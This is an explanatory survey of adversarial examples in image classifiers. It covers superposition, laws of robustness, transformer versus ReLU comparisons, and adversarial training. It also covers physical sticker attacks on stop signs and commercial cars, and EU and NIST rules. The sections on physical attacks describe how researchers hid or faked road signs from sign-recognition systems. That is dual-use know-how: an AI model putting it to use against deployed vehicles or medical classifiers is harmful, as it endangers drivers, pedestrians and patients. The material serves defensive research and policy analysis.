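Suppose four numbers, x1 to x4, measure the evidence for four classes, and the largest marks the correct class. A network that can store only two numbers might keep x1 − x3 and x2 − x4 as the scores of classes 1 and 2, and use their negatives as the scores of classes 3 and 4. For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1), class 1 wins by 0.5 to 0.4. Changing each number by 0.026, to (0.574, 0.526, 0.126, 0.074), makes class 2 win by 0.452 to 0.448, although class 1 still has the most evidence. Half of this effect comes from x3 and x4, which are irrelevant to the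 choice between classes 1 and 2. A network with four dimensions could keep all four numbers, and an attacker could then make class 2 beat class 1 only by raising x2 above x1, which would also change the correct answer.

Stevinson and colleagues derived the best attack for any linear network of this kind. Let w_c be the direction from which the network reads the score of class c. An attacker limited to a given l2 length raises the score of a rival class k over that of the correct class j the most by changing each input i in proportion to vᵢ · (w_k − w_j).

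They then trained linear networks on larger versions of the task, with up to 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The changes found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction given by the formula, where 1 means the same direction. This is weak evidence, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the score difference. Removing the compression was a better test. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any budget they tried. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The larger number of classes cannot fully explain this drop, since a network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2%.

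These networks contain no activation function, so superposition can cause adversarial examples without ReLU. When Stevinson and colleagues applied ReLU to the class scores, the similarity to the formula was 0.96 for 30 classes and 0.92 for 90, the same as without it. The layer that stores the features remained linear, so the test shows that ReLU at the output leaves the attack unchanged, but not what ReLU does between hidden layers.

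The experiments also suggest why some attacks transfer between networks. When certain features often occurred together in the training data, networks with different starting weights arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the features were independent, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks transferred.

In experiments on real images, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of several networks. They measured how each attack pushed the classes other than the correct one and the target, and compared this with the pattern predicted from the overlap of class directions. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In a ResNet-50, which uses ReLU, it fell from 0.80 to 0.33. The effect appears in very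 different architectures.

Robust accuracy, however, hardly depended on the width of this layer. Under an l-infinity budget of 2/255, the transformer's accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, although the average overlap between class directions fell from about 0.6 to 0.12. Stevinson and colleagues saw this as evidence that lost capacity isn't the only cause of fragility. The result also means that removing most of the overlap at the output barely protects an image classifier. Overlapping features in earlier layers may still matter, but the paper reports only preliminary experiments on them.

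Using an l2 penalty to shrink leftover random weights may remove one weakness but worsen another. In a transformer without a narrow layer, strengthening this penalty reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, related robustness to the size of a network. Suppose the training labels are partly random, and a network fits them more closely than anyone could without memorising some of the noise. With n training points of d values each, scaled to length about 1, and p parameters, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of order

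√(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. The proof requires weights of moderate size and inputs spread out roughly as on a high-dimensional sphere.

A counting argument explains the formula. On such a sphere, a function with Lipschitz constant L is close to its average almost everywhere. The probability that it differs from the average by a fixed amount at a random point is about e^(−d/L²), so the probability that it matches n random labels is about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions. One of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which gives the law.

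For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. If the law's unknown constants are 1, a network that memorises noisy labels needs about that many parameters to keep its Lipschitz constant near 1. The counting argument holds for any activation function, so replacing ReLU doesn't help. But the law doesn't cover data without label noise, and a bound on the Lipschitz constant doesn't give the slope near real images.

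For a network with one hidden layer of m units, p is about md, and the law becomes √(n/m). Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that this holds even for arbitrarily large weights. That was not obvious, because networks with one more layer can break the law if their weights are large enough. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, a preprint of July 2026, proves the conjecture for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation function, up to a logarithmic factor. If the inputs are uniform on a sphere or Gaussian and the labels are random signs, every such network that fits the data has, with high probability, a Lipschitz constant of at least

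c · √(n / (m · log(Cmnd))),

where c and C are constants.

The proof depends on kinks, because two units whose kinks lie on different hyperplanes cannot cancel each other's jumps in slope. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L therefore cannot jump by more than 2L, however large the individual weights are. In the toy network, L is 2 and the slope jumps by √2 at each kink, below the limit of 4. This bound on the jumps leaves few enough functions for the counting argument to work.

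The proof relies on kinks, so it doesn't cover smooth activation functions. For general activation functions with arbitrary weights, Shmalo has results only for networks one, two or three units wide, and the three-unit result requires sufficiently high dimension. Bubeck and Sellke's version of the law already covers smooth networks with moderate weights, so the missing proof is not evidence that the law fails for them.

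### The size of network that robust fitting requires

*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) studies how many parameters a ReLU network needs to correctly classify any N training points and every input within a distance μ of them. The labels need not be noisy. The answer depends on the ratio ρ of μ to half the smallest distance between two points of different classes. At ρ = 1, the neighbourhoods of the closest two such points touch.

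Fitting the points without robustness takes about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors and the weights attached to the inputs. Kim and colleagues proved that robustness requires no extra parameters when the ratio ρ is at most 1/(5N√d), which is less than one ten-millionth for CIFAR-10. For ratios above 1/(5√d), or 0.0036 for CIFAR-10, they constructed robust networks with about Nd²ρ⁴ parameters, which is about 30 billion at ρ = 0.5.

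They also proved that some datasets require at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d) units in the first hidden layer. One such dataset has d + 1 points, with the origin in one class and the d points at distance 1 along the coordinate axes in the other. The output of a first layer with m units depends only on the input's projection onto some m-dimensional subspace. For at least one of the d axis points, this projection has length √(m/d) or less. If that length is less than ρ, an attacker can move that point and the origin towards each other, each by less than ρ/2, until their projections are the same. The network then assigns both to the same class, so it misclassifies one of them.

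With 3,072 inputs and ρ = 0.5, the first layer needs at least 768 units, or about 2.4 million weights. The argument does not depend on ReLU, because the two inputs become indistinguishable before any activation function acts on them.

Ordinary image classifiers often have tens of millions of parameters, which is between 2.4 million and 30 billion, so these bounds don't show that such classifiers are too small to be robust. The bounds also concern the worst possible dataset. Even when a robust network exists, training may miss it, as the work on implicit bias showed.

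### Comparing ReLU networks with vision transformers

Vision transformers offer a practical test of whether adversarial examples depend on ReLU, because they are built differently from convolutional networks and commonly use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. They divide an image into patches and combine information from them using attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the image. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reported that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks and relied less on fine detail. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a survey, notes that early claims like this were often based on comparisons between large, heavily pre-trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks.

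*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared two more closely matched networks. ResNet-50 uses ReLU and has about 25 million parameters, while DeiT-S is a transformer that uses GELU and has about 22 million. After 100 passes through ImageNet, both had a clean accuracy of about 77%. Under AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step, accuracy fell to 17.8% for the ResNet and 22.1% for the transformer. At the usual budget of 4/255, both fell to zero, so replacing ReLU and convolution together gave no useful protection without a defence.

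After Bai and colleagues trained both networks on adversarially altered images, the transformer had 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and the ResNet had 26.41%. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised the ResNet's accuracy to 35.51%. This suggests that the activation function matters more than attention for robustness under such training.

The training recipes still differed because each network trained badly with the other's optimiser and data augmentation. When Bai and colleagues trained the transformer with the ResNet's simpler recipe, its accuracy under a 100-step gradient attack fell from 40.3% to 31.9%, close to the ReLU ResNet's 32.3%. The gap closes either when the ResNet uses GELU or when the transformer uses the simpler recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause.

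Other comparisons give conflicting results. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark with aligned training settings, found transformers more robust to adversarial changes but less robust to natural noise. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) used adversarial training to adapt 40 pre-trained networks to six small datasets. It ranked them by their accuracy on clean images, under common distortions such as blur, and under attacks that included AutoAttack in three norms. A convolutional network did best on every dataset. The best network overall was a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design that itself uses GELU, so this result is only weak evidence about ReLU.

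Newer defended models have the same problem of confounded causes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists AutoAttack accuracies at 4/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images. ResNet-101, a ReLU network, has 42.2% and ViT-B, a transformer, has 49.7%, but ViT-B is almost twice as large and was trained on a longer schedule. The closest match is between ConvNeXt-L (60.1%) and the transformer Swin-L (62.3%), which both have just under 200 million parameters, similar training and GELU units. Attention therefore seems to make little difference when the activation function and size are matched.

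*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, 2021) found that attacks transfer poorly between vision transformers and convolutional networks. If adversarial examples came only from non-robust features in the data, and both kinds of network learned the same features, attacks should transfer well. The architecture therefore seems to influence which features a network learns or how it stores them.

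### Competing and compatible explanations

Adversarial examples would not disappear without ReLU, since linear networks with superposition have them, and so did the undefended GELU transformer and the sigmoid networks of 2013. ReLU could still make the problem worse, which is compatible with all three of the other explanations. Fragile patterns or a shortage of parameters could set a limit on robustness that no activation function can remove, while the activation function determines how close training comes to that limit.

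The activation function could matter even under superposition, because interference adds up many weak signals. ReLU passes these signals on if they are positive, whereas Min and Vidal's polynomial ReLU suppresses them. Training Stevinson and colleagues' narrow-layer classifiers with polynomial ReLU would show whether it also reduces interference on real images.

The explanations based on non-robust features and implicit bias conflict more sharply, over whether better training can help. In the artificial example with 3,072 values, it cannot, because no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, an accurate and robust network exists, but gradient descent doesn't find it. A photograph can contain both patterns that are fragile in themselves and patterns that a network could use robustly, so how much a new activation function or training method can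 achieve depends on how much of the network's accuracy comes from the fragile ones.

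## What the weakness means for safety-critical image recognition

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker edits the pixel values that the network receives. Someone who wants to mislead a car can usually change only the road sign and cannot control how the camera photographs it. The danger to people depends on how much of the attack's effect remains when the image of the sign reaches the network, and on how the rest of the system responds when the network is wrong.

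### From pixels to objects

A digital perturbation only has to work on one fixed image. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, listed what makes a physical one harder:

- The camera's distance and angle change all the time as a car approaches, and light and weather vary too.
- The attacker can alter the sign but not the background.
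- The change must be large enough for the camera to register it.
- Printers reproduce colours only approximately.

A digital attack may need to change each pixel by less than one brightness step, but printing and camera noise easily swamp changes that small. Physical attacks therefore often make large changes to a small part of the object. Suppose the network is linear, with slopes of average size m over n pixel values. A sticker that covers 5% of the picture and changes the values there by half the brightness range can then shift the score by up to 0.05 × 0.5 × mn = 0.025mn, as much as changing every value in the picture by about six brightness steps. This is only a rough guide, because such a large change crosses many of a ReLU network's linear regions. The sticker's l-infinity norm is 0.5, about 16 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so a network that withstands every change within that budget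 may still fail against a sticker.

Because the view of an object changes, attack algorithms search for a single pattern that fools the network on average over many photographs and simulated views of the object. This limits the attacker, since the pattern has to suit the network's slopes at many images at once.

Carmakers also keep their networks secret, so an outsider has to design the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it transfers.

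### The sticker experiments

Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in shapes that passers-by might take for graffiti. They photographed it from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. Their first classifier, LISA-CNN, had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and distinguished 17 types of American road sign with 91% accuracy. With the best sticker design, it classified the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign from all 15 positions. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and the network misclassified it the same way in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Without stickers, it classified the sign correctly every time.

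A second network, trained mostly on German signs, produced the attacker's chosen label for 80% of the still photographs and 87.5% of the video frames. Eykholt and colleagues don't name the activation function of either network, though ReLU was the usual choice for such classifiers. They also put one sticker on a microwave, and Inception-v3, a standard ReLU network, classified it as a phone in 90% of the test positions.

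The margins were sometimes small. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN's confidence was 37% for the speed limit sign and 31% for the stop sign. A sticker design that spelled out words succeeded from only two thirds of the positions.

The attackers also knew the networks' weights and cropped the sign out of each image by hand before classifying it, two advantages they would lack on a road. When they cropped the images partly at random, LISA-CNN still misclassified the sign 90% of the time, but output the attackers' target class only 70% of the time. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene and classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection within months. Eykholt and colleagues replied by extending their method to YOLO, a widely used family of detectors.

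*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) described several such rounds of claim and counterclaim and noted that digital attacks often fail in the physical world. It proposed putting the sticker on the camera instead of the sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. Its altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a car's sign recognition under real driving conditions. This showed that a commercial product could be vulnerable, but it did not establish how common the problem was.

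### Tests on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They used four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They tried to stop the cars from recognizing stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs by attaching printed patches to the signs.

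Wang and colleagues chose the three published methods that had already stopped unfamiliar networks from detecting physical signs: the extended sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and the methods of Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks. The rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better against the original target models, so the later failures probably weren't due to poor copies.

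Each method produced one pattern with YOLOv5 as the substitute model and another with Faster R-CNN, a detector that examines the image in two stages. The team drove each car past each sign three times on an empty rooftop car park, in bright sunshine at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Without patches, the cars never missed a sign.

| Car | Signs it recognises | Successful attack combinations | Remembers a sign that has disappeared |
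|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | stop | 0 of 6 | no |
| C2 | stop and speed limit | 2 of 12 | yes |
| C3 | speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C4 | speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, although the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. Jia and colleagues' method had the highest published rate, 89.8%, but failed against every car. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. One was the extended sticker method, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its own paper. A commercial system can therefore be easier to fool than the academic models researchers use to develop attacks.

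Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination reliably. An attack with a true success rate of 63% would fail three times in a row in 5% of such tests. Across all the combinations, though, 84 of 90 runs failed, so the low overall rate is much more certain. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while they tested one model from each of four brands.

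The experiment also shows that these studies reveal little about ReLU. The Faster R-CNN that Wang and colleagues used is built on ResNet-50, a ReLU network, while current versions of YOLOv5 use SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Each of these substitutes produced one successful pattern, so an attacker doesn't need a ReLU network to design a physical attack. Nobody outside the companies knows which activation functions the cars' networks use, so the results cannot show whether C2 was fooled because of its activation function, its training or something else.

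### From a wrong frame to a wrong decision

A camera approaching a sign takes many pictures, and an attack that fools the network in most of them may still fail, depending on how the system combines the network's answers for each picture.

Wang and colleagues found that three of the cars, C2, C3 and C4, store signs by location. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. These three still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from frame to frame, typically discards an object within three seconds after it disappears.

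With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while one who wants to fake a sign has to succeed only once. If there are k such moments and the attack succeeds at each one independently with probability p, hiding a sign succeeds with probability pᵏ and faking one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Wang and colleagues expect at least two to five such moments at normal driving speeds. For k = 5, the table compares these rules with a majority vote, which Eykholt and colleagues had expected cars to use.

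| Attack and rule | p = 50% | p = 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a sign, majority vote | 50% | 97% |
| Hiding a sign, one correct detection is enough | 3% | 44% |
| Faking a sign, one false detection is enough | 97% | over 99.9% |

An attack that succeeds in 85% of video frames will almost always hide a sign from a car that takes a majority vote across frames. It will hide the sign less than half the time from a car that keeps every detection, but fake signs are far more dangerous to such a car because it keeps false detections too.

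Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to attacks designed with full knowledge of the target detector. The extended sticker method hid the sign in nearly every frame from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. It averaged 56.8% over all distances. After allowing for memory and averaging over several speeds and detection times, the researchers put its success rate at 6.6%. Against six other detectors, the three attacks averaged 39.1% per frame and 12.6% after the same correction.

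Against the six other detectors, Zhao and colleagues' method had a corrected success rate of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one. The car tests covered only hidden signs, so their low success rate does not show that faking a sign would also rarely work.

Memory probably explains only part of the resistance in the car tests. C1 resisted every attack without such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled, C2, had it. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor and leave the other causes open. The low speed may also have helped. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The slow approach gave the cars many more chances to detect the sign, so hiding a sign may be easier at ordinary traffic speeds.

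The formulas also assume that success at one distance is independent of success at another. In the car tests, all three runs of each combination had the same outcome, which suggests that chance plays a smaller role than the formulas imply. If a pattern that works at 25 metres is also more likely to work at 10, hiding signs is easier than the formulas predict and faking them is harder.

A second source of information can catch an error if the attack doesn't affect that source too. For speed limits, the source could be a map, though it may be out of date and doesn't show temporary signs. Wang and colleagues looked through the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no evidence that the system uses anything besides the camera. Maps cannot explain the failed attacks, because the signs were temporary ones on a rooftop car park, which no map shows.

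The last safeguard is the driver, who can still read a stop sign with stickers on it. If the driver is paying attention, a missing symbol on the dashboard does no harm. The missing symbol matters more if the driver has come to rely on the display, and most if the car reacts to signs by itself.

### Face recognition and medical images

A physical attacker has easier conditions at a door with face recognition than on a road. The attacker stands still at a predictable distance, often in constant light, and can choose what to wear. According to Eykholt and colleagues, Sharif and colleagues had fooled face recognition systems by printing adversarial patterns on eyeglass frames. Eykholt and colleagues regarded this as evidence about stable environments, and chose to study road signs because conditions on roads vary much more. A door can also have other safeguards, such as a card reader or a guard,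 which the attacker would have to get past too.

A medical scan usually reaches the classifier as a file, which an attacker can alter without having to print anything or get it past a camera. Experiments with digital perturbations therefore apply more directly to medical scans than to images taken on the road. However, the attacker needs access to the hospital's systems or to the file in transit. Someone with that access might find it simpler to swap two patients' scans or change the written report, and a network that resists adversarial examples would not prevent either.

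Human review protects patients only if the reviewer sees the image. An adversarial scan looks unaltered to a person, so a doctor who reads it independently would probably reach the right diagnosis and notice that the classifier disagrees. But if the doctor sees only the scans that the classifier flags as suspicious, an attacker can keep a diseased scan from the doctor by making the classifier label it healthy.

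Researchers carried out all the attacks in these road-sign studies, and neither Eykholt and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a case of anyone using such a sign against the public. The results show what a capable attacker could do, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a driver is to encounter an adversarial sign.

### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act addresses adversarial examples directly in Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page uses "robustness" differently from machine-learning researchers, to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity.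 It requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act specifies no perturbation budget, attack or minimum robust accuracy. It leaves the appropriate level of robustness open, and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers also have to balance the article's accuracy and robustness requirements, because defences against adversarial examples usually reduce clean accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the gap between these legal terms and machine-learning research to help those who write the standards.

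Those standards are late, and their delay was one reason why the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

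According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly after it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

In the amended text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because the type-approval rules for motor vehicles are among the laws listed in Section B of Annex I. Article 107, reprinted in DATUREX's *Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts further rules under vehicle law on AI safety components. The protection for road users therefore depends on those rules.

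It also depends on what counts as a safety component. The Digital Omnibus excludes systems that only assist users or make things more convenient for them. A sign display that only informs the driver might fall under this exclusion, but a system that brakes for a stop sign would be much harder to exclude.

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a common vocabulary and taxonomy for attacks and mitigations. It treats adversarial examples as evasion attacks, much as the EU law does. It is guidance and creates no legal duties.

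## Adversarial training as robust optimisation

The most widely used defence against adversarial examples is to train the network on them. At every training step, an attack alters the images to maximise the network's loss, and the network learns from the altered images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack in 2014. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) stated the idea as an optimisation problem and showed that it works with a stronger attack. Most defended image classifiers today use this method or a variant of it.

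### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss L(θ, x, y) over images x and labels y. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. Solving both would give a guarantee against attacks within the budget. If the worst cross-entropy loss on an image is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct class keeps a probability above one half under every permitted change, so no such attack on that image succeeds.

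Computing the exact inner maximum is infeasible for a network of useful size, so training uses the loss that a particular attack achieves. A low training loss therefore shows only that this attack fails.

### The algorithm

Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step with a small step size α. For each batch of images, training goes as follows:

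1. Start from a random point x⁰ within the budget around the original image x.
2. Take a step that raises the loss, xᵗ + α sign(∇L), where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Project the result back into the budget. For an l-infinity budget, this means resetting any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
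5. Hold the altered images fixed and update the weights with an ordinary gradient step on their loss.

For CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, measured on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, the attack starts it at 105, and its gradient is always positive. The first step moves it to 107 and the second to 109. That exceeds the budget, so the projection sets it back to 108, where it stays for the remaining steps.

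The random start matters for ReLU networks because their gradient can vanish. In the toy network, an attack that starts at (−2, 0) never moves. An l-infinity budget of 1.5 is enough to reach the other class, but only one random start in 18 lands where the gradient leads to it. This is an extreme case, because large networks rarely have all their units switched off.

To see how well PGD solves the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues attacked individual images from 100,000 random starting points each. The attacks ended at many different points, in directions nearly at right angles to one another, but the final losses were almost the same, without outliers. They concluded that attacks using only gradients were unlikely to find a much higher loss, and conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

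This has held up well for the network they trained on CIFAR-10, which had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. In RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, an early version of the leaderboard, AutoAttack lowers its robust accuracy only to 44.04%. An ordinarily trained network on the same leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

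### Differentiating through the maximum

Step 5 treats the altered images as constants, although they depend on the weights through the worst change δ*. The gradient of the worst loss might therefore seem to require differentiating through the whole attack.

Under certain conditions, Danskin's theorem lets us compute the gradient of the worst loss without tracking how δ* changes with the weights. At a maximum, the loss is flat in every direction in which δ can still move within the budget, so a small shift in δ* barely affects the loss. The gradient of the worst loss therefore equals the ordinary gradient with respect to the weights, computed at δ*. The theorem requires the loss to be continuously differentiable in the weights, and this gradient is well defined only if the worst change is unique.

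ReLU networks violate the first condition, because the slope of a unit jumps at its kink. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this, and also that PGD finds only approximate maxima, but observed that the worst loss still fell steadily during training. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) gives the usual justification, which is that the points where the loss has a kink have measure zero, so a random point almost never lands on one. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an attack doesn't choose its points at random. For example, two ReLU units can produce max(0, z) + max(0, −z) = |z|, and an attacker who wants to minimise this score will move towards the kink at z = 0. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) relies instead on proofs that the loss of a very wide ReLU network is "semi-smooth", meaning roughly that its kinks are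 too slight to disrupt small weight updates.

Even without ReLU, ties between the worst changes to an input can cause trouble. Take the classifier f = a·x1 + b·x2 for the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) from the discussion of tilted boundaries, with a = 1 and b = 0. Changing x2 has no effect on the score, so every permitted value of x2 is equally bad. If the attack returns a negative x2 for the first point, the gradient step lowers b below zero. The attacker can then lower that point's score by raising x2, so this part of the update increases the worst loss. Training usually works anyway, because other parts of the update outweigh this one and updates from later attacks correct it.

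### Smaller slopes around the data

Adversarial training makes a ReLU network less sensitive by penalising its slopes. Suppose the whole budget around an image lies in one linear region, with slopes g₁ to gₙ. The attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of their absolute values, so the worst logistic loss is exactly

log(1 + e^(−y·f(x) + ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|))).

Ordinary training lowers only the first term in the exponent. It does not favour f = x1 over f = x1 + 10·x2 on the two points above, since both have a loss of 0.31. With an l-infinity budget of 0.2, the worst-case loss is 0.37 for the first and 1.46 for the second, so adversarial training removes the tilt. Scaling up all the weights doesn't help a tilted classifier, because the slopes grow along with the score.

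In a real network, the budget covers many linear regions. PGD searches across them, so a network that is flat at the image but steep nearby still has a high loss. To lower that loss, training has to reduce both the slopes and how much they change between regions. Figures from Mądry and colleagues are consistent with this. On their CIFAR-10 network, a single step of the fast gradient sign method reduces accuracy from 87.3% to 56.1%, three quarters of the drop caused by 20 steps of PGD. The network is therefore close enough to linear for one step to find most of the errors, but not all of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur's count of linear regions supports the same conclusion for CIFAR-10, but not for MNIST.

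For linear classifiers, theorists know which solution adversarial training converges to. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied logistic regression with an l-infinity budget, on data that a linear classifier can separate even after the worst allowed changes. They proved that gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the direction with the largest robust margin, which is the direction that maximises the smallest score after the attack. An earlier proof required step sizes that shrink exponentially with the number of inputs, making them too small to be practical.

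One of their examples has two positively labelled points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and a perturbation budget of 0.25. Under ordinary training, the direction of the weights converges to (2, 1). An attack can move the first point to (0.25, 0), where the second coordinate contributes nothing, and adversarial training converges to the direction (1, 0). The distance to this limit shrinks like ln(ln t)/ln t after t steps. If that formula already holds after a million steps, the weights are still about 11 degrees from (1, 0).

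Feng and Paudice also found that the loss behaves worse than in ordinary training. For a fixed dataset, it falls roughly like 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but for any number of steps there is a dataset on which training is still far from the optimum. On such data the loss also rises again infinitely often. The theorems don't cover ReLU networks. For neural networks, Feng and Paudice report only experiments. In these, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights rose at first and then gradually fell, whereas in ordinary training it levels off near the largest value at which the step size is stable.

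### Training a small network to the global optimum

Training a ReLU network is normally a nonconvex problem, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 how to avoid this for networks with one hidden layer by rewriting the problem as a convex one. Others have extended the idea to adversarial training.

The method fixes in advance which training images each unit is active on. A unit's output is then linear in its weights, and its incoming and outgoing weights appear only as a product, a vector u. The score of every training image is therefore a linear function of these vectors, and the usual l2 penalty on the weights becomes the sum of their lengths. The optimisation problem has two vectors for each possible activation pattern, one for units that raise the score and one for units that lower it. Linear constraints ensure that each unit is active on the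 chosen images.

To include an attacker, one requires the pattern to hold for every permitted change. A unit meant to be active on image xᵢ must satisfy

u · xᵢ ≥ ε(|u₁| + … + |uₙ|),

and an inactive one must have u · xᵢ below the negative of the right-hand side. The network is then exactly linear over the whole budget around every training image, so the formula for the worst logistic loss applies. The problem remains convex, and a solver can find its global optimum without running any attack.

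The result is optimal only among networks that have no kinks within the budget of a training image, and a network with kinks there might have a lower worst-case loss. A greater obstacle is the number of activation patterns, which can reach about 3.8 trillion for just 100 images with ten values each. In practice one has to sample a few patterns and gets the optimum only for that sample, so the method is of little use for photographs. It does show that robust training is difficult partly because of the search over activation patterns.

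### Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

PGD makes training slow, since every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), a training iteration with the usual ten steps takes about nine times as much computation as one without PGD. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, but Mądry and colleagues found that, for large perturbation budgets, networks trained with it had no robustness against PGD and performed poorly on clean images.

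This happens because one step finds the worst change only if the loss is nearly linear over the budget. Suppose the score along the attack direction is

f(t) = 1 − 4t + 8·max(0, t − 0.5),

where t is the share of the budget used. At t = 0 the score is 1 with a slope of −4, so a linear forecast for the full budget is −3. But a single ReLU unit switches on halfway and bends the score back up, so that f(1) = 1. Single-step training tests only this end point and measures no damage. At t = 0.5, however, the score is −1, and the class has flipped.

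A network can therefore lower its training loss either by reducing its slopes or by bending so that the single step overshoots the region containing the adversarial examples. If training switches from the first to the second, accuracy against the single-step attack rises while accuracy against PGD collapses, often within a short period. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, a form of gradient masking that the training itself produces. Kinks make such bends easy to form, but smooth networks can form them too.

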